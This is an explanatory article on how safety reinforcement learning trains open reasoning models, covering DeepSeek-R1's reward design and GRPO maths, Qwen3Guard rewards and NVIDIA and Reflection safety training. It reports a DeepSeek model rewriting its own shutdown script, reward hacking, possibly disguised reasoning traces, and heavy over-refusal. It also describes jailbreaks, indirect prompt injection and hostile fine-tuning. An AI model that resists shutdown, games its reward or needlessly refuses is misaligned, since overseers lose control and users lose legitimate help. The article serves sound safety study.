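# Safety reinforcement learning in open reasoning models: what it does and does not guarantee

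## Open reasoning models, and four things a safety guarantee could mean

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a language model that anyone can download from its developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek. In a May 2026 test, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine found that it refused every harmful request made plainly, but almost none once the testers tried to bypass its refusals (*Security Stress Test*, 2026).

Both results are correct and concern the same model. People could fairly call it safe if they care about plain requests, or defenceless if they worry about determined misusers. Developers of such models often try to secure refusals with a *safety RL stage*, a part of training that uses reinforcement learning to reward safe responses to both harmful and harmless requests. What that stage can guarantee depends a good deal on what people mean by "safe".

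### From raw text to a reasoning model

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. Each piece depends on all the text before it and on the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. A model often has many billions of them. gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released for download, has about 117 billion, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

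Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model's weights so that it better predicts billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts. Developers call the result a base model. It contains a lot of information and can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions, let alone decline some of them.

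In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts along with the responses they want, including refusals, and train the model to reproduce those responses.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of learning from worked examples. A scoring procedure rates each response, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. In mathematics, a program can check the answer. Nobody can write such a program to decide whether a reply to someone planning a poisoning is acceptable, so developers often use a *reward model*, a second model that learns to score responses.

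In practice the order is looser, and developers alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them, but all of these stages adjust the same weights. Training a model at a late stage to refuse a question does not by itself delete what the model learned about the answer in pretraining. OpenAI tried to address part of this problem before pretraining gpt-oss, by filtering hazardous biological material out of the training text.

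A *reasoning model* is a language model trained, largely through reinforcement learning, to write out its working, called a *reasoning trace*, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. A model without a trace immediately answered "sugar cube", then gave poor reasons. A reasoning model worked through the clues and considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle. It noted that height and drowning have little to do with how people make or use pencils and candles, and chose the coffee bean.

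The trace is ordinary text generated by the same weights as the final answer. This slightly complicates judging safety, because the trace can contain objectionable material even when the answer is a refusal. OpenAI chose not to train the traces of its gpt-oss models directly, so that others could monitor them for misbehaviour. It warned developers not to show users unfiltered traces, but anyone who downloads the weights can read them in full.

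An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Many people reserve the term "open source" for models whose training data and code are also public. Few developers release all of these, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open models. The weights are enough for most purposes, good and bad. For example, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models is a file of under 14 gigabytes and runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, without an OpenAI account or an internet connection.

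### Counting refusals

A refusal is a response that declines to help. Testers usually begin with *direct requests*, which are harmful requests that make no attempt to disguise the harm or get around the refusal. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on these but be useless, so careful testers also count *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. Over-refusal often happens because a request resembles a harmful one. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program because "kill" can also refer to violence.

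A *jailbreak* is an input designed to make a model give help it has learned to refuse. Some are texts that people share on social media, and others are generated by software.

Few testers read every response. Most use a *judge*, a model that labels responses as safe, unsafe or refused, and the judge's instructions determine what the results measure. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) instructed two of its judges to look for "meaningful assistance toward a harmful, dangerous, illegal, or unsafe goal". Refusals, redirections to something harmless, and empty or irrelevant answers all counted as safe. This is a sensible rule for counting harm, but a model too confused to answer would also be rated very safe.

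Testers compute two fractions from such labels. The *safety score* is the share of a fixed set of test prompts on which a judge finds the response safe. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests that get harmful help under a given attack. In early 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania gave 50 jailbreak prompts to DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model. It blocked none of them (Fortune, 2025), so the attack success rate was 100%.

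When the requests and the judge are the same, the attack success rate is one minus the share of safe responses under attack. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) comes close to this setup because it draws on one collection of harmful requests, uses one automated classifier as judge, and separates plain requests from attacks. Often, though, a developer's safety score and a critic's attack success rate come from different prompts and different judges, so the two can't be compared directly. A low attack success rate also applies only to the attack tested, and another attack on the same model may succeed much more often.

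### The model and the service

Most people use models through a service. ChatGPT, for instance, is a service that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. A service may also include *external filters*, which screen inputs or outputs and are separate from the model's weights. A filter can block a harmful answer that the model has already written.

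According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the evaluator Concordia AI found in late 2026 that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. The gap gives some idea of how much of a model's apparent safety can lie outside its weights, although rewriting a shutdown script is not misuse by a user.

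A test through a hosted service therefore measures weights and filters together, and a good result may depend heavily on filters that people who download the model don't receive. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the systems, and some of them would have to add safeguards to match those in OpenAI's own products. DeepSeek made a similar distinction in December 2026. Under its new release policy, it must evaluate downloadable models separately from its website and its programming interface (API), which other software uses to send requests, and test the weights without service-level safeguards, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

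A developer that hosts a model also has more control over it. It can update the filters, monitor how people use the model, cut off an abuser or shut the model down. It can't do any of this to a copy that someone has downloaded, altered and passed on. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the main boundary between its access levels at the point where the developer loses this control.

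### Four claims

Someone who calls an open reasoning model safe against misuse could mean any of the following:

1. It refuses direct requests like those tested.
2. It refuses harmful requests in the new forms that ordinary use brings.
3. It holds against people who attack it through a chat window or programming interface.
4. It holds against people who can change its weights.

The claims are listed from weakest to strongest, and each is meant to include the ones above it. Let r(x, w) be the chance that a model with weights w gives harmful help on input x. Under claim 1, the average of r is low over requests like those in the tests. Under claim 2, the average is also low over the harmful requests that real users make. Under claim 3, r itself, not just its average, stays low even for the worst x that an attacker can find with the time and access available. Under claim 4, r stays low even when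 the attacker also chooses w.

Claim 1 needs the least evidence. A tester gives the model harmful requests that were absent from the training data, has people check a sample of the judge's labels, and also measures over-refusal. Even if a model responds safely to all of 300 randomly drawn requests, its true failure rate on requests of that kind could still be as high as about 1% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n). Tests can also become too easy. OpenAI's recent models do so well on its standard set of disallowed requests that the company no longer finds the set useful for measuring progress.

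Testing claim 2 requires requests that the standard tests did not anticipate, taken from real use or made to resemble it. Suppose someone asks a model for help with an advertisement for a flat, and they discuss the photographs and the rent. Many messages later, it becomes clear that the flat does not exist and the person wants to collect deposits from strangers. A model that would refuse a plain request for a fraudulent advertisement may well keep helping here, even though the person has not used a trick to get around its refusals.

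OpenAI has figures for something close to this. On standard requests for help with non-violent illicit activity, gpt-oss-120b gave no unsafe responses, a score of 1.000. On a newer set of conversations, most of them with many turns and closer to what OpenAI's products receive, it scored 0.692 in the corresponding category, so about three responses in ten were unsafe. In that category the model meets claim 1 and fails claim 2. OpenAI deliberately made the newer set harder and expected lower scores, so the drop does not measure unfamiliarity alone. The scores of the three other OpenAI models in the comparison, two of them closed, fell by even more.

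A harmful request can also take a new form by being split into fragments. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), two safety-trained versions of a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 responded safely every time a harmful request was stated outright, but less reliably when they had to piece it together. The paper treats the fragments as an attack, but whether such a case belongs under claim 2 or claim 3 seems to depend on whether someone scattered them deliberately.

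Attackers who meet a refusal try something else, so evidence for claim 3 has to come from tests by an *adaptive attacker*, someone who studies a model's refusals and changes the attack until it works. The tester should report the best attack found and the access, effort and number of attempts it took.

How often safeguards fail depends heavily on how many attempts an attacker gets. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards around half of the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 50% chance in ten attempts corresponds to a p of just under 7%. A tester who made one attempt per request would then find that the same safeguards held 93% of the time. Attackers learn from their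 failures, so real attempts are not independent, and single-attempt figures are even less informative than the formula suggests.

A high score on a fixed list of known jailbreaks is weaker evidence than it looks. When OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests about non-violent crime, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.979, far above its 0.692 on the lifelike conversations. The underlying requests differ, so the two figures are only loosely comparable. But a model that satisfied claim 3 would have to do well on both, because an attacker can also hold an ordinary conversation.

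Claim 4 concerns people who can modify the model instead of rewording the request, either by training it further on examples of compliance or by editing the weights directly. To test the claim, testers have to do the same, with a realistic budget, and measure how much of the refusal behaviour survives. OpenAI accepted for gpt-oss that tests of open weights should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify them. It ran an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, in effect safety RL with the reward reversed.

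OpenAI, however, wanted to know how much dangerous biological and cyber capability the model could reach after hostile training, and it concluded that the model stayed below its threshold for high capability. This result is not evidence for claim 4, but it is a reason to worry less if the claim is false. Claim 4 is also harder to support because nobody can recall weights after release, so the refusals would have to survive methods that people have yet to invent.

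## The safety stage of DeepSeek-R1, step by step

A safety RL stage assigns a reward R(q, o) to each response o that the model writes to a prompt q, whether harmful or harmless. The reward depends at least partly on how safe the response is, and training adjusts the weights to raise

J = the average of R(q, o), over the training prompts q and the responses o that the model samples.

J is an average over a fixed collection of prompts, so it is similar to claim 1, that a model refuses direct requests like those tested. J contains no term for the worst input an attacker could find.

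DeepSeek-R1 is the natural example because its training recipe is public. DeepSeek released the model in January 2025 with a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that it later expanded. In September, *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025). The team added details about the model's training data and safety in response to referees' comments, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

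Developers were already using reinforcement learning to make chatbots helpful and less toxic before DeepSeek-R1, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* points out. R1 set the pattern for open reasoning models, in which developers add a learned safety reward to the rewards for correct reasoning late in training. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that almost all the 2025 work on reinforcement learning in language models "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another". Later developers changed the method, mainly in what they reward as safe.

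### Three things that resemble a safety RL stage

Supervised safety tuning trains the model on responses chosen in advance. For a prompt q and a chosen refusal o*, it raises log π(o* | q), where π(o* | q) is the probability that the model writes o* in reply to q. Reinforcement learning doesn't require a prewritten refusal, but the model has to produce one by chance before the reward can reinforce it.

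*CHASE* (2026), a method for training models against jailbreaks, combines the two for this reason. It first uses reinforcement learning to produce a model that refuses some of the time, then samples many responses from that model and uses the best refusals as targets for supervised tuning. If the model never refuses a prompt, another model has to write the target.

Neither reinforcement learning nor supervised training is reliably stronger. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared plain reinforcement learning with six supervised methods. On an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning cut the rate of harmful responses on one set of requests from 52% to 19%, while the supervised methods ended between 21% and 48%. On Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the rate after reinforcement learning was 28%, and four of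 the six supervised methods did better. Reinforcement learning also raised the R1 derivative's refusals of harmless requests from 0.4% to almost 26%. The harmless prompts matter because a reward for safety alone can easily teach a model to refuse too much.

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers works the same way, except that R comes from a program that scores a maths answer 1 or 0, or runs submitted code against tests. A wrong program can still pass weak tests, but a response can't earn the reward just by sounding correct. The quality of the labels behind a safety reward limits how reliable that reward can be.

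The supplement to the *Nature* article describes an external filter that DeepSeek uses on its own service and that does not change the model's weights. The system first checks the user's query against a list of keywords. If a keyword appears, the system sends the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with eleven written safety standards, and uses that model's assessment to decide whether to retract the response. DeepSeek recommends that other companies offering R1 build a similar filter.

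### From base model to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. It had already used this model to train a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. R1-Zero was good at reasoning, but its responses were hard to read and often mixed languages. DeepSeek trained R1 in four steps and named the intermediate versions Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

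| Step | Starting weights | What training rewards or imitates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start fine-tuning | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Thousands of readable reasoning traces | Dev1 |
| Reasoning RL | Dev1 | Correct answers, in one language | Dev2 |
| Broad fine-tuning | DeepSeek-V3-Base again | About 800,000 selected responses | Dev3 |
| Final RL | Dev3 | Correct answers throughout; helpfulness and safety in the last 400 of 1,700 steps | DeepSeek-R1 |

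The cold-start data came largely from R1-Zero. DeepSeek collected thousands of its traces, kept those that were readable and reached the right answer, and had people rewrite some of them in a conversational first-person style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek did this mostly to make a better product, and acknowledged in the supplement that the style might lead users to trust the model more than they should.

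DeepSeek then trained Dev1 with reasoning RL on mathematics, programming, science and logic. It left out mathematical proofs because it could not check them reliably. It also added a reward for keeping the trace in one language, equal to the share of the trace's words in the target language, although this slightly reduced performance.

In broad fine-tuning, DeepSeek used Dev2 to generate several responses to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual answers and other tasks, some of them from DeepSeek-V3's training data. It then trained the original base model, rather than Dev2, on the combined set, so the weights produced by reasoning RL did not carry over into R1.

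Up to this point, the published recipe contains no reward for safety. Some of the fine-tuning examples may well be refusals, but DeepSeek doesn't count them separately in its breakdown of the data into mathematics, code, science, logic and general tasks. Nearly all the examples are single exchanges, so the model can't have learned much from them about declining a request whose purpose becomes clear only late in a conversation.

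DeepSeek also released six smaller models under the R1 name, made by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples, with no RL stage. The reasoning examples came from Dev2, before training used any safety reward. Someone who runs one of these smaller models on a laptop is using a model that never went through R1's safety stage, despite its name. Any refusals come from the underlying Qwen or Llama model or from the fine-tuning examples.

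### Two reward models

The final RL stage used both questions with checkable answers and general questions. For the general questions, DeepSeek trained two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness.

For the safety model, DeepSeek assembled 106,000 prompts with responses that carried the label "safe" or "unsafe". The reward model learned to score each response by itself, a *pointwise* method. In the notation of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper,

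Reward_safety = RM_safety(Response).

The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses to the same question, with one marked as better, a *pairwise* method:

Reward_helpful = RM_helpful(Response A, Response B).

A comparison ranks one response above the other even if both are terrible, and it doesn't show how good the winner is. Pointwise labels can mark both responses as unsafe, which suits safety, where the question is usually whether a response is acceptable. Under the comparison prompt in the supplement, a judge considers whether the answers are helpful, relevant, concise and, where needed, creative. The prompt doesn't mention harm, so a clear and complete answer to a dangerous question could easily win.

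The helpfulness reward model scores only the final summary written for the user, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety reward model scores the whole response, including the reasoning trace, so it can give a low score even if R1 works out how to make a poison in its trace and then declines to answer.

That choice makes sense for a model whose traces anyone can read, but it makes the traces less dependable for monitoring, which OpenAI wanted to avoid with gpt-oss. When a reward penalises unsafe-looking traces, the model may learn to reason more safely, or it may learn to write traces that look safer, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

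DeepSeek assigned each general question to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and the question received only the corresponding reward. The full reward was

Reward = Reward_reasoning + Reward_general + Reward_language,

where

Reward_reasoning = Reward_accuracy + Reward_format,

Reward_general = Reward_reward-model + Reward_format,

and Reward_reward-model is either Reward_safety or Reward_helpful. The format reward checks that the response separates its trace from its answer, and the language reward is the one from reasoning RL. A question from the safety set has no known correct answer, so its reward consists of the safety score plus small matters of presentation.

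Splitting the questions into a helpfulness set and a safety set avoids having to decide how much helpfulness is worth a given amount of risk. But the reward for a safety question then doesn't favour a useful response over a blunt refusal, unless the safety labels happen to do so. Otherwise, the pressure against over-refusal has to come from the helpfulness questions and carry over to the safety questions.

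R1 answered 63.7% of questions correctly on a Chinese test of factual knowledge. DeepSeek wrote in the *DeepSeek-R1* paper that the model could have exceeded 70% without safety RL. The score was lower mainly because safety RL had made the model inclined to refuse certain questions. DeepSeek did not list these questions, so some of the refusals may have been intended.

### From scores to weights

DeepSeek used *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) to update the model's weights based on rewards. In reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model being trained. For each question, the model samples a group of responses, and GRPO compares them with one another. During R1's training, each group had 16 responses and each step covered 32 questions, for a total of 512 responses per step.

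The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often as large as the model, to predict the eventual reward from a partial response. This takes a lot of memory, and the prediction is difficult for reasoning models because the model may reverse a conclusion a thousand words later. GRPO replaces the prediction with the group's average reward.

If the responses to one question receive rewards r₁, …, r_G, the *advantage* of response i is

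Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely.

Take four responses to a harmful request. Two refuse and receive a safety reward of 1, and two comply and receive 0. The mean is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5:

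- each refusal has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1;
- each harmful response has an advantage of (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.

The update raises the probability of the two refusals and lowers that of the other two responses. If only one of the four responses had been a refusal, its advantage would have been about +1.73, against −0.58 for each of the others, so GRPO reinforces a rare good response more strongly than a common one.

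If all four refuse, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1, the mean is 1, and every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so in practice programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator, and all four advantages are zero. The model learns nothing about safety from this question, which is fine because it already refuses. If all four comply, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and the advantages are again zero, so the model also learns nothing from the questions on which it does worst.

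Chen and colleagues worked out how often this happens. If a model responds safely to a question with probability p, the chance that a group contains both safe and unsafe responses is

P = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

If each response has a 0.9 probability of being safe, a group of 16 contains both safe and unsafe responses about 81% of the time. At a probability of 0.99 or 0.01, this falls to about 15%. In one set of experiments with yes-or-no safety rewards, half of the groups of eight were entirely unsafe.

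Finer reward scores rarely tie exactly, but that only partly solves the problem. The advantage depends on the ranking and relative spacing of the scores, not the absolute size of the gaps. Scores of 0.52, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.50 yield the same advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1 as before. If all four responses are harmful and the differences are mostly noise, GRPO will reinforce two of them as strongly as if the gaps were large. The pointwise safety model can give the whole group low scores, but subtracting the group's mean removes that information.

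The full objective that GRPO maximises, averaged over questions, is

(1/G) Σᵢ [ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β·D_KL ].

Here ρᵢ is the probability of response i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. The clip function limits this ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and taking the minimum means that moving the ratio past this range in the rewarded direction during one update doesn't increase the objective.

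The last term is the *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It discourages the model from drifting away from a saved copy of itself, the reference model. GRPO estimates the divergence for a sampled response as

D_KL = π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1,

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the current model and the reference give that response. If they agree, the ratio is 1 and the penalty is zero. If the current model has become twice as likely to give the response, the penalty is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1, or about 0.19.

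DeepSeek set β to 0.001, so a penalty of 0.19 subtracts only about 0.0002 from the objective, while advantages are around 1. It also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. DeepSeek explains in the supplement that a model may train for thousands of steps and needs room to explore. These settings are sensible for mathematics, where the checkable reward keeps the model on course, but they only weakly restrain a model trained on a learned reward. After each replacement, the penalty keeps the model close to the version it has drifted to.

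The penalty can't replace the training signal that is lost when all four rewards are equal, either. The advantages are then zero, so the penalty is the only term left in R1's published objective, and it only pulls the model back towards the reference. Chen and colleagues also studied training with an entropy bonus, an extra term that favours variety. On difficult harmful prompts, the responses became more varied but remained unsafe.

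### Why the safety reward ran for 400 steps

The final RL stage lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used only checkable questions for the first 1,300, then added the general questions and the two reward models for the last 400. According to the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, training longer on the reward models' scores could lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what the developers wanted.

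A learned reward measures the quality the developers care about, but with some error. Early in training, most ways of raising the score also improve the quality. As the easy improvements run out, more of the high-scoring responses score well because of the error, and training reinforces them just like real improvements. If a safety reward model slightly overrates responses that begin with a warning, for example, training could produce a model that warns the user and then helps with a harmful request anyway. DeepSeek accounted for this possibility in its external filter, whose instructions count unsafe content as a violation even when it comes with a disclaimer.

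DeepSeek published one graph of reward hacking, in the supplement. It covers about 700 steps of training with the helpfulness reward model. The reward that training was maximising rises (on an axis from 3 to 5), while the share of Codeforces programming problems that the model solves at the first attempt falls (on an axis from 28% to 36%).

This is good evidence about the helpfulness reward but only indirect evidence about the safety reward, for which DeepSeek published no such graph. A pointwise model trained on 106,000 labelled prompts might be easier or harder to exploit than one trained on comparisons, but the exploitation would certainly be harder to spot. The hacking showed up in Codeforces results because programs either pass their tests or fail, whereas a model could exploit a flawed safety reward without getting worse at programming. To detect that, developers would need a separate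 measure of safety that was better than the reward model, and if they had one, they would probably train on it.

Computing cost probably doesn't explain the limit. DeepSeek put the rental price of R1's own training, apart from R1-Zero and the preparation of data, at $82,000, so it could have afforded another few hundred steps. It could also have retrained the reward model as R1 changed, so that exploiting the model's errors no longer earned reward. DeepSeek cited the extra resources and complexity of such retraining as a reason for using no learned rewards in R1-Zero. Stopping early was simpler, and it seems to have avoided obvious damage. On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench, a programming test, R1 solved 34.4%, slightly more than the 33.2% Dev3 solved before the final stage, though the 1,300 steps of training with checkable rewards may have hidden some loss.

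The 400-step limit allows little safety training. If the batch size stayed the same, 400 steps covered 12,800 questions. DeepSeek's pool for reinforcement learning held roughly 160,000 questions, of which 12,000 were about harmlessness. If DeepSeek sampled the pool evenly, those steps included about 950 safety questions, and R1 generated around 15,000 responses to them. DeepSeek did not publish the actual mix, which may have favoured safety questions. But even if all 400 steps had used only safety questions, they would have covered each of the 12,000 about once.

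A short stage can still change behaviour a good deal, as the extra refusals on the Chinese test suggest. R1 had probably seen many refusals before, at least in pretraining text, and a reward can make an existing behaviour more common fairly quickly. The reward has much less effect on requests that the model always answers, because GRPO can't reinforce refusals that never appear in its sampled groups. More steps might produce refusals to some of these requests, but they would also give the model longer to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

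## What the reward counts as safe

The simplest reward for a safety RL stage scores refusals:

R(q, o) = 1 if response o is a refusal, and 0 otherwise.

A model that refuses every prompt earns the maximum reward of 1 each time. It cannot earn more by learning to distinguish a request for a nerve agent from a request for a cake recipe. If the training prompts include harmless requests like the cake recipe, answering them lowers its reward.

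Rewarding safe responses instead of refusals, the obvious fix, did not stop a model trained by Alibaba's Qwen team from refusing almost everything. A model can respond safely to a harmful request without refusing, for example by explaining how to recognise a phishing email to someone who wanted one written.

### A guard model as the judge

The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the experiment. Qwen3Guard is a family of guard models, which are judges that developers can also run as external filters. They label a response safe, unsafe or controversial. "Controversial" means that whether the response is harmful depends on the context or on whose rules apply.

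The labels follow a written list of categories that includes violence, hacking and suicide, but also copyright violations and false information about government actions or historical events, which another developer might well leave out. To find controversial examples, the team trained pairs of classifiers on different proportions of safe and unsafe text, then labelled as controversial any example on which a pair disagreed. Changing the proportions alone changed how the classifiers labelled borderline examples, so the boundary of "safe" depends on the mix of training data as well as the written list.

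The team then used a guard with 4 billion parameters to train Qwen3-4B, a small model that can answer with or without a reasoning trace. For a prompt x, a trace t and an answer y, the "guard-only" reward was

r(x, t, y) = 1 if the guard labels both t and y safe, and 0 otherwise.

"Controversial" earned 0. The prompts came from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and all of them were harmful, some of them plain and others disguised.

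Before training, Qwen3-4B answered each prompt eight times. The team dropped every prompt whose eight responses were all safe or all unsafe because, as in GRPO, a group of responses with the same reward provides no training signal. This left about 13,700 examples for training with a trace and 6,700 for training without one. The filter saves computing time, but it also discards the requests that the model helped with all eight times. A prompt that gets a safe response one time in twenty has only about a one-in-three chance of being kept (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34).

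The team did not use Qwen3Guard to judge the final test, because it would miss any reward hacking that exploited its own errors. They instead used Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model, and WildGuard, a separate classifier that also counted refusals. Qwen3-235B is not fully independent of Qwen3Guard, since another version of it helped label Qwen3Guard's training data. The test used 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak's evaluation set, so the prompts were similar to the training material.

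The table gives the results in per cent. "Chat" is the win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a test of general helpfulness. The last three columns are AIME 2025 (mathematics), LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) and GPQA (difficult science questions).

| Qwen3-4B | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refused | Chat | Maths | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace, before | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
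| No trace, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| No trace, hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| With trace, before | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| With trace, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| With trace, hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

The guard-only reward produced near-perfect safety scores and a refusal rate of over 95%. The team doesn't report refusals separately for harmful and harmless prompts. But if the refusal rate covers all 2,210 test prompts, a model that refused every harmful prompt would still have to refuse about 64% of the harmless ones to reach 96.6%.

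The model learned to refuse harmless prompts as well, although the reward did not require it. The guard model labels a refusal safe almost by definition, and training included no harmless prompts on which a refusal could lower the reward, so refusing was the surest way to earn it. Mathematics scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only safety and mathematics would have judged the training a success.

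### Penalising refusals too

The team's second reward, the "hybrid" in the table, adds a score W(x, y) for helpfulness from another reward model, WorldPM:

- min(−10, W) if the guard finds the trace or the answer unsafe;
- min(−5, W) if the answer is a refusal;
- W otherwise.

An unsafe response earns at most −10 and a refusal at most −5. Since every training prompt was harmful, the model lost reward for refusing requests that most people would want it to refuse. To score well, it had to write something useful that the guard would not classify as unsafe, like the advice on recognising phishing.

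Qwen3-4B learned to do this fairly well. It refused less often than before the safety training, and its chat score rose. WildGuard classified at least 97% of its responses as safe, the figure the team quotes in its discussion. Qwen3-235B, however, classified about one response in seven as unsafe without a reasoning trace and one in six with a trace.

The two judges agreed to within 0.3 points on the guard-only model but differed by 12 to 14 points on the hybrid one. Refusals are easy to judge, but a response that takes up a harmful request and stops short of the harmful part is much harder, because the judge has to decide where the harmful part starts. A reward that discourages refusals therefore relies more heavily on its judge. The judge here, the 4-billion-parameter guard, had an F1 score of 84 out of 100 on a set of reasoning traces and answers labelled by people. F1 combines the share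 of unsafe responses that a judge catches with the share of responses it flags that are actually unsafe.

### Larger models and weaker reward models

For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA used preference pairs that penalised over-refusals as well as unsafe answers. Safe responses are ranked above unsafe ones for harmful requests, and answers are ranked above refusals for harmless requests. A reward model trained on both kinds of pair can't do well by always preferring refusals.

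For Super, NVIDIA went further and gave each safety prompt its own response policy. Small classifiers looked for signs such as a risk of self-harm or a malicious instruction hidden in other text. Depending on the result, the policy called for helpline information, a refusal with a short explanation, or an answer to the benign part of the request. A model that refused in all three cases would score as equally "safe" on many tests, but someone in distress would be worse off with it.

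These policies shaped examples for supervised fine-tuning, not the reward. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA reused Super's 45,000 English examples for its largest model and added about 15,000 translated ones in each of six languages. It translated each translation back into English and dropped the 10–15% per language that had drifted too far from the original.

Ultra has 550 billion parameters. While training it and its predecessors on human preferences, NVIDIA noticed that larger and more capable models increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when the reward model was smaller or less capable. Reward models that reason before they score helped, but substantial failures remained, so NVIDIA built a new reward model from Ultra.

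NVIDIA made this observation about a reward for good conversation. A safety reward may behave differently, but there are reasons to expect the same problem. DeepSeek stopped using its learned rewards after 400 steps to avoid reward hacking. Qwen's 4-billion-parameter guard scored a model of its own size, so Qwen's result may not hold when the same guard is used to train a model a hundred times larger.

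*Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes using a program, rather than a learned judge, to reward AI agents for resisting *indirect prompt injection*. In this attack, someone plants an instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email or a patient's chart. NVIDIA built tasks in which the user needs one tool and the planted instruction calls for another, such as one that changes or sends data. The program counts the agent as having resisted if it didn't call the attacker's tool with the attacker's arguments.

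A program like this is hard to fool with a polite disclaimer, but it checks only whether the agent took the planted action, so an agent that does nothing counts as resisting every injection. In tests by the AI company Reflection, planted instructions succeeded against NVIDIA's Ultra in 1.2% of cases on one set of tasks and 4.6% on another. Without any attack, Ultra completed 60.8% and 21.7% of the users' tasks, respectively. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attributes part of the low attack rate to Ultra not acting at all. Reflection ran these tests in its own agent software, which may not have suited Ultra.

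### Beam: five harmful tasks for each harmless one

Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters that Reflection released in November 2026. Reflection separately trained an agentic teacher on coding, mathematics and search, and an alignment teacher on safety, accuracy and conversation. It then merged their abilities into Beam.

Safety tasks had a fixed weight of 5% in the alignment teacher's reinforcement learning. They included single requests, long conversations, jailbreaks and cases where an agent was about to take a dangerous action. Unlike the Qwen team, Reflection mixed in harmless tasks, one for every five harmful ones. It also dropped tasks that the model already handled reliably after supervised fine-tuning.

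The judge first classifies what the model did and then applies a simple rule:

| Request | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Answers | Refuses, or redirects to something else |
| Harmful | Refuses, or redirects to something else | Answers |

The judge also receives context that depends on the task. In a long conversation it gets the earlier turns, and for an agent it also gets a description of the unsafe action. For a jailbreak it gets the harmful request that the jailbreak is based on. This matters most when an attack encodes the request or hides it among innocent questions, because a judge that sees only the disguised version might mistake a harmful answer for a harmless one.

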